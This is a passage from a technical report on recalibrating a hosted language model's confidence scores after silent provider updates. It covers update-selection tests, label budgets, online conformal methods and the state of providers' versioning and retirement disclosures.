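3. Compare the refit with the intercept-only update, using p degrees of freedom. If the refit is not significantly better, adopt the new intercept.
4. Compare the refit with the intercept-and-slope update, using p − 1 degrees of freedom. If the refit is not significantly better, adopt the new intercept and slope. Otherwise, adopt the refit.

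One example from Vergouwe and colleagues is a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. Its developers used seven predictors and 409 patients from hospitals in the United States and Germany, of whom 20% had indolent cancer. Among 278 men from a Dutch screening programme, 49% had indolent cancer, and the model's predictions were far too low. The calibration intercept was 2.58, so the true odds were about 13 times the predicted odds (e^2.58), but the slope was 1.01, close to the ideal value of 1.

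The refit was much better than the old model (a statistic of 326 with 8 degrees of freedom), so some update was necessary. But it was not significantly better than changing the intercept alone (7.3 with 7 degrees of freedom, p = 0.40), so the procedure stopped at the intercept change. Anyone who compared the refit with the old model alone would have adopted the refit, which was overfitted. Its slope in new patients would have been about 0.86, or 0.76 if the researchers had used only the first 100 men.

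A deployer can shorten the procedure by making the intercept-and-slope map the largest update considered. The deployer first compares this map with the old one, where the test statistic must exceed 5.99 at the 5% level, and then with the intercept-only map, where it must exceed 3.84.

In the insurance example, the second comparison is the difficult one. The silent update halved the slope and left the intercept at zero. Suppose the firm checks the same number of answers at each of three confidence levels and fits only an intercept.

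| Stated confidence | Share right after update | Intercept-only repair | Intercept-and-slope repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 0.634 | 0.531 | 0.634 |
| 0.909 | 0.759 | 0.789 | 0.759 |
| 0.969 | 0.849 | 0.922 | 0.849 |

The intercept-only map is right on average, but with it the firm still accepts answers at 0.969, of which 15% are wrong. The firm needs about 56 checks for an 80% chance of finding that the old map has failed, and about 215 for the same chance of finding that a new intercept is not enough. With a number of checks in between, the procedure will often choose the wrong repair. When an update may have changed how extreme the confidence is, a deployer should probably fit the slope from the start, whatever the test result. It should also check answers at several levels of confidence, because answers at a single level can't separate the slope from the intercept.

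### When updating helps and when it does harm

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested repeated updating on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted it to 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009 and followed 10,948 more until 2015, while mortality fell from 17.8% to an average of 13.2%. Each quarter had about 456 patients, of whom about 60 died. The table shows the results of updating every quarter with one quarter of data, and includes the slope with eight quarters of data for comparison.

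| Strategy | Brier score | AUROC | Slope, one quarter of data | Slope, eight quarters of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| New intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.758 | 0.803 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.917 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.118 | 0.635 |
| Refit everything | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.021 | 0.761 |

The refit estimated 15 parameters from about 60 deaths, and its predictions were so extreme that almost none of their spread was meaningful. Closed testing also did badly with one quarter of data, because five of its 12 updates were full refits. The procedure limits the error in a single decision, but here it made 24 decisions in a row. Re-estimating one or two parameters worked well at every interval, and slightly better when done more often.

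Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, tested model updating under the faster changes of the COVID-19 pandemic. They predicted whether patients in 12 New York hospitals would survive for 28 days. Survival rose from 77% among the earlier patients to 89% among the later ones. After every 500 new patients, their software checked the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 0.03. Over 25,677 later patients, the average gap was 0.119 with the original model, 0.021 with a new intercept, 0.016 with a new intercept and slope, and 0.014 with re-estimated coefficients. The AUROC was almost the same without updates (0.758) as with a new intercept and slope (0.755). Levy and colleagues chose to update the intercept and slope because this did almost as well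 as the larger updates and needed fewer patients.

Updating can also make a good model worse. In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) simulated quarterly updates to a survival model. In the scenario where the event rate never changed, every updating method left the calibration intercept and slope further from their ideal values than not updating did, because each update added the random error of a new sample. Similarly, if nothing had changed and the insurance firm refitted the intercept on 50 answers with a stated confidence of 0.909, the new confidence figure could easily fall anywhere between 0.79 and 0.96.

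Tanner and colleagues also tested recalibration on real COVID-19 deaths in Britain, where adjusting to a temporary change made predictions worse. They recalibrated the model's intercept on the quiet months from August to October 2020 and tested the result on the following winter. The calibration intercept was 3.16, which means roughly 24 times as many deaths as predicted. The original model, fitted during the first wave, had a calibration intercept of only 0.56.

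These results favour frequent small updates for a steady decline such as the one in transplant deaths. For a silent update, it makes more sense to refit the map after an alarm and then leave it alone. Some methods instead adjust after every case and come with a guarantee. A provider may also withdraw an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, so a deployer should keep its old maps and use a replay set to check whether one fits again.

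### Old data after a sudden change

In the transplant study, adding older patients did the small updates no harm, because risk had changed little over two years. After a silent update, old answers can do much more damage. Suppose the firm refits its map on its latest 2,000 checked answers at 0.909, of which 500 came after the update. The observed share of right answers is

0.75 × 0.909 + 0.25 × 0.759 = 0.872

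The new map would still be 11 percentage points too high. The 500 new answers alone would give an estimate with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the firm is much better off discarding the other 1,500. To do this, it needs to know when the model changed, which is another reason to run a cheap hourly test of the endpoint.

Discarding old answers may leave very few to work with. The firm can then shrink the new map towards the old one, which means choosing a and b to maximise

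log-likelihood of the new answers − a² / (2s²) − (b − 1)² / (2s²)

The penalties pull the map towards a = 0 and b = 1, which would leave the old confidence unchanged. The setting s is the size of change the firm considers ordinary. Tanner and colleagues used a Bayesian version, which takes the old coefficients as its starting belief and widens the uncertainty around them with a "forgetting factor" below 1. It performed best in most of their simulations, and its coefficients moved more smoothly than those from refitting.

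Suppose, for example, that only the slope needs repair, and that its true value and s are both 0.5. The firm spreads its checks evenly over the three confidence levels used earlier.

| New checked answers | Weight on the new answers | Typical repaired slope | Old 0.909 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 0.65 | 0.817 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.54 | 0.776 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.761 |

Without shrinkage, ten answers could produce a slope anywhere from −0.14 to 1.14, and a negative slope would assign the highest confidence to the answers that were originally least confident. With shrinkage, the old map counts for about as much as four new answers, so it steadies the estimate at first and has less influence as more answers come in. However, the repaired map stays too confident for a while. A small s would prolong this, so a firm that has confirmed a large change should not set s too low.

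The firm can shorten the wait by sending a replay set of 500 stored claims to the changed model and fitting a provisional map the same day. It can then use newly audited claims to correct the map wherever current claims differ from the stored ones.

### Are 50 labels enough?

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practical guide to models that return quick decisions with probabilities, states that as few as 50 labelled examples are enough to recover most of a model's calibration. Roitman cites a paper called "Recalibrating decision models with fifty labels", but the identifier in the guide's reference list belongs to a different paper, Li and Yang (2026), *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, a mathematical study of how far many related questions can share their labels. The results listed in that paper do not include a 50-label finding.

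What Li and Yang did prove is still useful to a deployer with many kinds of request. Suppose there are m kinds with n labels each, and their calibration curves have the same general shape. If each curve differs from the shared shape by a constant of at most τ, the smallest achievable error, measured as excess Brier score, is of the order

(mn)^(−2/3) + min(τ², 1/n)

The first term is the error from learning the shared shape, and every label helps to reduce it. The second is the error from estimating the shift for each kind of claim, which only that kind's n labels help to reduce. With 300 kinds and 16 labels each, learning every curve separately gives an error of about 0.16. Sharing the shape reduces the first term to about 0.0035, and each shift adds at most about 0.06. So a firm with few labels per kind of claim should fit one common curve and give each kind its own intercept.

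*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) also gives the figure of 50 some support. It tested an open model that estimates medical risks without any training on the hospital's own outcomes. The model ranked patients well by their risk of dying in hospital, with an AUROC of 0.926, but its average risk estimate was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of patients died. Platt scaling with 50 labelled patients cut the ECE from 0.286 to about 0.03 and left the AUROC unchanged.

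That result is weaker than it looks, because a map that gave every patient a risk of zero would have an ECE of 0.026. Only 2.2% of the patients available for fitting had died, so a random sample of 50 would include about one death, and a third of such samples would include none. With 200 labels, the error ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the hospital's yes-or-no predictions. According to the paper's abstract, 50 to 200 labels reduced the error for deaths to 0.007, which is below that range.

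The number of labels in the rarer class seems to matter more than the total. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) recalibrated models that detect emotions in text on three datasets. On one, about 50 random labels worked nearly as well as the full set. On another, most emotions were rare, so small samples often contained no positive examples and larger ones were needed. When the researchers made sure that both classes were present, 25 labels were almost enough. A deployer can't arrange this in advance because it doesn't know which answers are wrong until it has checked them. On the third dataset, more labels hardly helped, so small samples were not the main problem.

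Small samples also make the outcome depend more on chance. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) set thresholds for passing uncertain texts to a person. With 20 labelled texts per language, the method met its target on average, but individual results had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, compared with 2 for 200 texts. The labels also had to come from the texts the system would handle. Lee and colleagues found the same when they fitted a temperature on medical exam questions and applied it to published case reports, where it raised the ECE from 0.071 to 0.112.

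For the insurance firm, 50 checks at 0.909 after the update would find about 12 errors, enough to show that the old map is wrong. But the true accuracy could still be anywhere from about 62% to 86%. Fifty labels are therefore a reasonable start for a map with one or two parameters when errors are fairly common, but too few for a flexible curve, for separate maps by type of claim, or for answers that are wrong only 1% of the time.

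### The repaired claims map

With enough labels, the firm finds that the intercept is 0 and the slope is 0.5. Its repaired map is

logit(repaired) = 0.5 × logit(old calibrated) = 0.25 × logit(raw)

This map replaces the old 0.909 with 0.759, the true share of right answers. An answer now needs log-odds of 2.197 after the repair to reach the 0.90 threshold, so its raw log-odds must be 2.197 / 0.25 = 8.789. That is a raw confidence of 0.99985, compared with the 0.988 needed before the update.

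The number of claims that still pass after the repair depends on what the update did. Suppose the raw log-odds used to follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so that 24% of claims passed. If the update made the answers worse but left the raw confidence unchanged, the repair makes the confidence figures calibrated again, but only 0.2% of claims reach the 0.90 needed to pass. Of 10,000 claims, the firm accepts 19 automatically instead of about 2,430, and its clerks have 32% more to review.

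If the model answers as well as before and only its raw log-odds doubled, the repair lets through exactly the same claims as before the update. A claim that used to have a raw confidence of 0.988 now has 0.99985, and the repair corrects for that shift.

In that case the firm might not need new labels. It would see the same answers with doubled log-odds on its replay set, and it could halve the slope of its map to compensate. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tested a related repair on language models that went through five rounds of further training. The original temperature still worked in most runs, but in three runs whose training included reference data, it left an ECE between 0.192 and 0.247. A temperature chosen without labels, by matching the spread of the model's probabilities, reduced this to between 0.057 and 0.075, about as good as refitting on labels. This kind of repair is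 safe only if accuracy hasn't changed, and identical answers on the replay set are good evidence of that.

A firm should keep its confidence threshold where it is even if automatic approvals collapse after an update, because the update hasn't changed the cost of a wrong payment or a review. If a wrong payment costs ten times as much as a review, the right threshold is 0.90, where the expected loss from accepting an answer equals the cost of one review. At 0.759, the expected loss would equal the cost of 2.4 reviews.

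### When recalibration is not enough

A single rising map can't improve discrimination, because it keeps the answers in the same order. If confidence has no relation to correctness, the slope b is 0 and the best map gives every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. Variance lost its usable signal in a similar way when it changed models. Binuya and colleagues cite the view that poor discrimination is a worse fault than poor calibration, because updating can correct only poor calibration. If the interval around the fitted slope includes zero, the deployer should stop relying on that signal.

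Human review is the safest fallback and the only one that works immediately. It costs the most per answer, but it also provides labels for the changed model's answers, provided that the clerks don't see the model's answer before giving their own.

Another confidence signal can restore some discrimination at lower cost. If the model's stated confidence has become useless, the deployer can try the agreement between repeated answers, or use both signals as separate predictors in one calibration map. This can change how answers are ranked by confidence, which recalibrating one signal can't. The deployer can also correct the model's confidence against a better-calibrated reference model. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) does this with a map that needs no labels, but someone still has to establish that the reference is better calibrated, which took about 750 labels in one of the paper's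 comparisons. A new signal also needs its own map, and a later silent update can break it too.

The simplest repair is to return to the pinned snapshot that the recalibration map was fitted to, if the provider still offers it. The map should then fit again, and the deployer can confirm this by rerunning its replay set and checking that the answers and confidence figures match the old ones. The fix lasts only as long as the provider keeps the snapshot available and unchanged. It may not be possible when a hosting company has changed how it serves an open-weight model, because the old configuration may have no name that the deployer can use to request it.

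A deployer has the most control when it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because the weights, precision and software change only when it changes them. It can also retrain the model, which is the top step of the updating ladder. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) examined 13 tasks on which Jev, a rented decision model, did worse than the methods in published papers. Recalibrating Jev closed 23% of the gap, and rewriting its questions closed 72%. A fine-tuned open-weight Qwen model closed 97%, using 500 training labels, several hundred more for validation and about an hour on one graphics processor.

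The rented model does better when few labels are available. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), a fine-tuned open model with 4 billion parameters needed between 500 and 2,500 labels to outperform Jev on three sets of classification tasks. A firm that has audited its claims for a year may already have that many, and most of them stay useful after a silent update because the right answer to a claim doesn't depend on which model first answered it.

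## Can validity be guaranteed whatever the provider changes?

A deployer can guarantee a long-run error rate whatever the provider changes, as long as it keeps learning which answers were right. The methods for doing this adjust after every labelled answer and require no assumptions about the model or the cases. But most of these guarantees cover only an average over time, and a deployer can meet them with useless results.

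### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose the insurance firm's model assigns each claim to one of ten categories and returns a probability for each category. The firm scores each category as 1 minus its probability, so unlikely categories score high. It then takes 99 claims whose right categories it knows and sorts the scores of those categories. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold q, and the set for a new claim contains every category with a score of q or less. If q is 0.85, the set contains every category with a probability of at least 0.15.

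The method relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 claims, old and new, is equally probable. The score of the new claim's right category is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, but the sets are then larger.

A silent update breaks exchangeability, because the stored scores come from the old model and the next score comes from the new one. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured the effect on eight small models by changing only their numerical precision and temperature. One test ran the models with 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Prediction sets calibrated in that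 configuration contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. Sets calibrated on the same models in the other 11 configurations contained it 63.9% of the time on average, and 50.8% in the worst case. A low temperature makes the probabilities more extreme, so when a model is wrong, the right answer often gets a probability near zero and falls outside the set. The effect varied between models and datasets, and some sets calibrated in a different configuration contained the right answer more often than intended.

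One defence is to calibrate in each known configuration and use the largest resulting threshold. The guarantee then holds for all of those configurations, but a deployer can't calibrate for an update it has never seen.

### Adjusting after every answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the threshold move. Let α be the target miss rate, α_t the working level at step t, and err_t 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. The threshold is the stored score at rank 1 − α_t, and after each label

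α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the level by 0.018 and makes the next set larger, while a hit raises the level by 0.002. The table follows the firm through an update, using 1,000 stored scores.

| Claim | Working level | Rank of the threshold score | Right category in the set? | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last before the update | 0.098 | 902nd | Yes | 0.100 |
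| First after it | 0.100 | 900th | No | 0.082 |
| Second | 0.082 | 918th | No | 0.064 |
| Third | 0.064 | 936th | Yes | 0.066 |
| Fourth | 0.066 | 934th | Yes | 0.068 |
| Fifth | 0.068 | 932nd | No | 0.050 |

Gibbs and Candès proved that, for any sequence of T answers,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

The proof is short. If the level falls below 0, the set contains every category and can't miss, so the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates then gives an identity that, as Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, point out, holds over any stretch of answers:

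misses beyond the target rate = (level at the start − level at the end) / γ

With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, the long-run bound is loose, allowing a miss rate of up to 28% over the first 1,000 answers and 11.8% over the first 10,000. The identity gives a tighter limit on the extra misses from one update. The level can't fall below −0.005, so if it is 0.1 when the update arrives, there can be at most 0.105 / 0.005 = 21 misses beyond the usual 10%, however bad the new model is.

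A larger step size shortens the run of errors but makes the sets less stable. Suppose that after the update the sets miss 2.5 times as often as the working level, so a level of 0.10 gives 25% misses and the firm needs a level of 0.04 to return to 10% misses. With γ = 0.02, the firm sees about 3 extra misses during the adjustment and the excess miss rate halves about every 14 answers, but the true miss rate then typically varies between 5% and 15%. With γ = 0.005, the firm sees about 12 extra misses and the excess halves about every 55 answers, but the true miss rate then typically stays between about 8% and 12%.

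The firm should also replace its stored scores with recent ones. If the new model's scores exceed nearly all the old ones, the rule can only alternate between sets that are too small and sets that contain everything.

### Meeting the target with useless sets

A method can meet the target without using the model at all. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of returning every possible answer 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%. This satisfies the long-run bound on any data.

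Opoku and Banahene came close to this result with a real language model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and answered 60.5% of a set of exam questions correctly. Every online method met the 10% target, but the decision rule called for abstaining or human review at least 99.9% of the time. The model often assigned high confidence to wrong answers, so only a threshold near the maximum could meet the target.

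Some of this waste is unavoidable. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) studies methods that predict a number with an interval. If the data arrive in random order, a method can meet its target miss rate with intervals about as short as the best fixed interval. On arbitrary sequences, a method that keeps its intervals close to that length must exceed the target miss rate, by a factor that depends on how short the intervals must be.

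The target also counts claims that a clerk reviews anyway. Suppose the firm accepts a claim when its set contains exactly one category and sends the rest to a clerk. If half the claims get a set containing every category, which cannot miss, 20% of the accepted claims can be wrong while the overall miss rate is still 10%.

### Reacting over short periods

A deployer doesn't know how large the next update will be, so it can't choose the ideal step size. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès run several copies of their rule side by side, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, and give more weight to the copies that have recently done best. In simulations with abrupt jumps, this method, DtACI, adjusted its step size faster than a rival that gave old and recent results similar weight. DtACI's guarantee covers every interval of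 a length chosen beforehand, such as 500 answers. Bhatnagar and colleagues extended this type of guarantee to intervals of all lengths at once by starting a new copy at every step and stopping it after a set time.

These short-interval guarantees limit regret, the extra loss compared with the best threshold or sequence of thresholds. They don't limit the miss rate itself, and *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that low regret alone doesn't ensure a useful miss rate on arbitrary sequences.

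Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, prove a stronger result under stronger assumptions. In one setting, cases are independent and their distribution stays fixed between abrupt changes. This reasonably describes silent updates if the firm's claims don't change. Their method tests for a change and discards older scores when it finds one. They measure the gap between actual and target coverage at each step, so coverage that is too high at one step can't offset coverage that is too low at another. The total gap is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible.

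Opoku and Banahene compared several online methods on text from GPT-2, an early language model, with a target of 10% for cases above the risk threshold. They switched between groups of prompts that differed in toxicity. In the 150 prompts after each switch, a fixed threshold failed 14.4% of the time, while versions of the 2021 rule failed between 9% and 10% of the time. Their own method, which also weights past prompts by similarity, did no better than DtACI in most settings. Because the tests changed the prompts while keeping the same model, they are indirect evidence about silent updates.

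### Controlling errors among accepted answers

For the insurance firm, the error rate among accepted answers matters more than how often a set misses the correct answer. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents ExAUL, a method that controls this error rate using only the answers' text and feedback such as a thumbs up or down. ExAUL measures confidence by agreement among five sampled responses and withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. It draws the threshold at random from 1,000 candidates, favouring those with better records. If a user marks an answer with a confidence of 0.8 as wrong, this counts against every threshold of 0.8 or lower, because each would have let the answer through.

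The guarantee is again loose at realistic sample sizes. After 30,000 questions, the bound, which holds with 95% probability, allows an error rate about 7.5 percentage points above the target, even if the system withholds nothing. Results were better than this in simulated conversations with GPT-5.4 and a target of 10%. The error rate was about 19% without withholding, and with withholding it had fallen to 11% after 15,000 questions.

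The guarantee applies to the average over all questions, not to each set of questions separately. When Lee and colleagues mixed two sets with the same 10% target, the error rate was 16% to 21% on the harder set and 5% to 7% on the easier one. Some methods give guarantees for chosen groups, but the deployer has to name the groups beforehand.

The test most like a silent update replaced the confidence score partway through. ExAUL brought the error rate back towards the target, but only by withholding more answers and using more questions. Most of the feedback in these experiments came from a smaller model that agreed with human annotators about 92% of the time, so ExAUL was controlling errors as labelled by that model.

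Few firms get feedback on every accepted answer. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) gives a guarantee when each label arrives with a fixed probability, as in a random audit. But fewer labels mean slower adjustment. If the 2021 rule needs 12 extra misses among the checked answers to adjust, and the firm checks 5% of answers, about 240 extra misses occur in total. If labels arrive only after a 90-day appeal period, the method can't react to an update for 90 days.

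### Calibrated probabilities for any sequence

A similar guarantee exists for confidence estimates. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. If the forecasts are predictable, the opponent can make the event happen whenever the forecast is 0.5 or less and prevent it whenever the forecast is higher. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the outcomes and therefore whatever update the provider makes.

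Later work showed that choosing at random between two neighbouring figures is enough. Suppose that events forecast at 0.70 have happened slightly too often and events forecast at 0.71 not often enough. If the next event happens, a forecast of 0.70 worsens the record at 0.70, while a forecast of 0.71 improves the record at 0.71. If it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. If the forecaster picks between the two figures with the right odds, these effects almost cancel on average.

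Calibrated estimates can still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, Gupta and Ramdas (2023) ran a randomised method on historical rain data and found that it ended up predicting the average. A method that did the same for the insurance firm would give every claim the same confidence.

Gupta and Ramdas therefore start from the model's own confidence. Their online Platt scaling adjusts the intercept and slope of the recalibration map after every label, instead of refitting the map once after an alarm. They measure its performance by log loss, which penalizes putting low probability on what happened. They prove that its total log loss exceeds that of the best fixed map by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. But the best fixed map is a poor standard after an abrupt update. If half the firm's answers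 at 0.909 came before the update and half after, the best single figure for them is 0.834, which is 7.5 points too low for the first half and 7.5 too high for the second.

A second step, which Foster and Hart (2023) named calibeating, sorts the adjusted estimates into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8. The simpler version replaces each estimate with the share of earlier answers in its bin that were right. Another version runs a randomised forecaster in each bin and guarantees, for bins of width ε, that

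expected calibration error ≤ ε/2 + 2 / (ε√T)

With ten bins, the limit is 0.25 after 10,000 labels and 0.07 after a million. A firm that checks 100 answers a day would need 27 years to collect a million.

The simpler version has no such guarantee, but it had the lowest calibration error in all of Gupta and Ramdas's experiments. The experiments included four public datasets with artificial drift, created in one case by sorting bank customers roughly by age. On these datasets, refitting an ordinary Platt map at regular intervals did almost as well as online Platt scaling. The drift was mostly gradual, so the experiments provide little evidence about abrupt updates, where answers from the old model would keep distorting each bin's average. A firm that knows when the model changed can avoid this by emptying the bins and starting again.

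## What do providers disclose about model changes, and what does the law require?

A deployer that knows when a model changed can discard outdated labels, refit its recalibration map and restart its monitors. Most providers announce new models and retirements, but they announce changes to models already in use much less consistently. None of the laws described below expressly requires a provider to tell customers that a model's calibration has changed.

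### Names that stay fixed and names that move

OpenAI offers GPT-5 as gpt-5-2025-08-07, a pinned snapshot, and as gpt-5, an alias that can move to a newer snapshot. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored the public documentation of nine model developers and seven hosting companies. All nine developers use versioned names. Five document a name that deployers can pin, and only two publish a list of the snapshots their aliases point to. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat had ten documented releases in 19 months, so a recalibration map fitted under that name would have lasted about two months on average before the model changed.

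Before the Claude 4.6 generation, a full Anthropic model ID included a date, and a shorter alias such as claude-sonnet-4-5 pointed to the newest dated snapshot. Anthropic describes newer IDs such as claude-sonnet-4-6 as pinned snapshots, although they have no date, which makes them look like aliases. In *模型 ID 与版本管理* ("Model IDs and versioning"), Anthropic promises that the underlying model stays the same for as long as its ID exists, but this promise does not cover the aliases for older models.

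This promise is stronger than Google's, but it covers only the underlying model. A new safety filter or a fault in the serving software can change answers while the weights stay the same, as Anthropic's own infrastructure faults did in 2025.

In July 2026, Google advised developers to use a specific stable model in production, adding that stable models "usually don't change". Its "latest" aliases switch to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. Google Cloud, its service for businesses, also has aliases that always point to the latest stable model. In May 2026, the alias for Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same name as the stable model it pointed to, so deployers couldn't tell from the name whether they had requested a fixed model.

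### What happens when a model retires

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. The table shows some recent retirements. Its Google dates come from Google's changelog and, for November and December, from Releasebot's copy of it, *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

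| Model | Announced | Takes effect | Notice | Requests to the old name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days | Fail |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days | Fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days | Fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | Fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
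| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | Go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days | Go to Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None in the changelog | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

A failed request interrupts the application, but it forces the deployer to choose a new model and fit a new recalibration map. Google instead routes requests to the replacement model automatically, which keeps the application running but leaves the old map in place. When it announced the switch from Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon, Google told customers that their existing software integrations would keep working because both models use the same request format. The integrations do keep working, but a recalibration map fitted on Argon's answers may not suit Carbon's.

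Google announces these switches, so they aren't strictly silent, but a deployer that misses the announcement is in the same position as one whose model was updated silently. Two of the switches also move customers to a lighter class of model, one from Pro to Flash and the other from Flash to Flash-Lite. Results from ffrench-Constant and colleagues for other Gemini releases suggest that such a move can badly damage calibration.

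Google's assurances have also been short-lived. In July it used Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example of a stable model, and on 8 October it began routing requests for that model to Gemini 3.6 Flash. On 18 September it described the Gemini 2.5 models as "not deprecated", and 45 days later it deprecated two of them. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for eight weeks when Google began redirecting requests for it. Google may have warned customers by email before the changelog entry. On Google Cloud, by contrast, a request for a retired model typically returns an error.

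OpenAI gave three months' notice before retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which seems to fall short of its own policy of at least six months for generally available models. OpenAI doesn't explain the shorter period in its retirement announcement. A customer on its developer forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". OpenAI does make retirements easy to track with software, because its list of models includes an optional shutdown date for each one.

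Sixty days is also short for anyone who has to collect outcomes. The insurance firm in the earlier example waits 90 days for appeals, so it could not complete even one batch for a replacement model in that time. It could use random audits instead, but the 384 checks needed for a margin of 3 percentage points would mean checking six or seven answers a day over 60 days, or about 27 a day over the two weeks that Google gave for Gemini 4 Argon.

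Companies that resell a model set their own retirement dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September, 143 days later. A deployer on Bedrock can use the extra time but can't rely on Anthropic's emails, which go to customers of Anthropic's own service.

### What comes back with each answer

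Responses usually include the name of the model that produced them. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, the name is only the provider's assertion, and no public mechanism lets an outsider verify that the weights, system prompt and safety filters match a particular evaluated version. No company in their sample discloses in its responses which route a request took. OpenAI's extra configuration code is little help because it keeps changing even for pinned snapshots, as Ristea and Mavroudis found.

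Change logs mostly record launches and prices. Eight of the nine developers keep one, but only three or four (Abraham and Bucknall give both figures) describe changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and two flag changes relevant to safety. Two offer a machine-readable log, which a deployer could use to trigger a replay set automatically.

Some hosts of open-weight models disclose technical details that the large developers don't. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to state the numerical precision of each model. For example, it serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision at which it serves the same weights. Precision matters for confidence estimates because a map fitted at one precision can fail at another. Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the files, and keeps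 old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall regard this as the strongest form of pinning they found. A remote customer still has to trust that Replicate runs the requested version, but any change to the files would produce a different hash.

Access to log probabilities now depends on company policy. According to O'Reilly, by the first half of 2026 OpenAI returned none for its GPT-5 models, Anthropic had never returned any, and Google returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Google had introduced them on its Vertex AI service only in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Companies probably withhold them to hinder distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. Log probabilities make distillation easier because they add information to each answer.

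The policy deprives deployers of a confidence signal and the cheapest test for model changes. The retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adds to the loss, because Chauvin and colleagues had monitored GPT-4o through its log probabilities. A deployer that uses log probabilities to estimate confidence should check whether a replacement model returns them before migrating.

Providers are also withdrawing the temperature setting. Anthropic removed it from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and Google deprecated it in July. The border-input test described earlier relies on a temperature of zero, so it won't work on a model that rejects the setting. Replay sets still work, but answers may vary more from run to run.

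Calibration results by version are harder to find than these other disclosures. Seven of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample publish quantitative safety results, and six compare versions, but those results mostly cover matters such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. An earlier survey of reports on major models found no calibration metrics after OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The most recent partial exception is Gemini Decision 1, a model for yes-or-no and multiple-choice decisions that Google released in November 2026. Google described the decisions as calibrated, but the release note, as Releasebot reproduces it, contains no figures. OpenAI advises customers who are changing models to compare outputs, latency and cost. A deployer that followed only this advice could miss a change in how often answers given with 0.9 confidence are correct.

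### Can anyone link a test result to the model in use?

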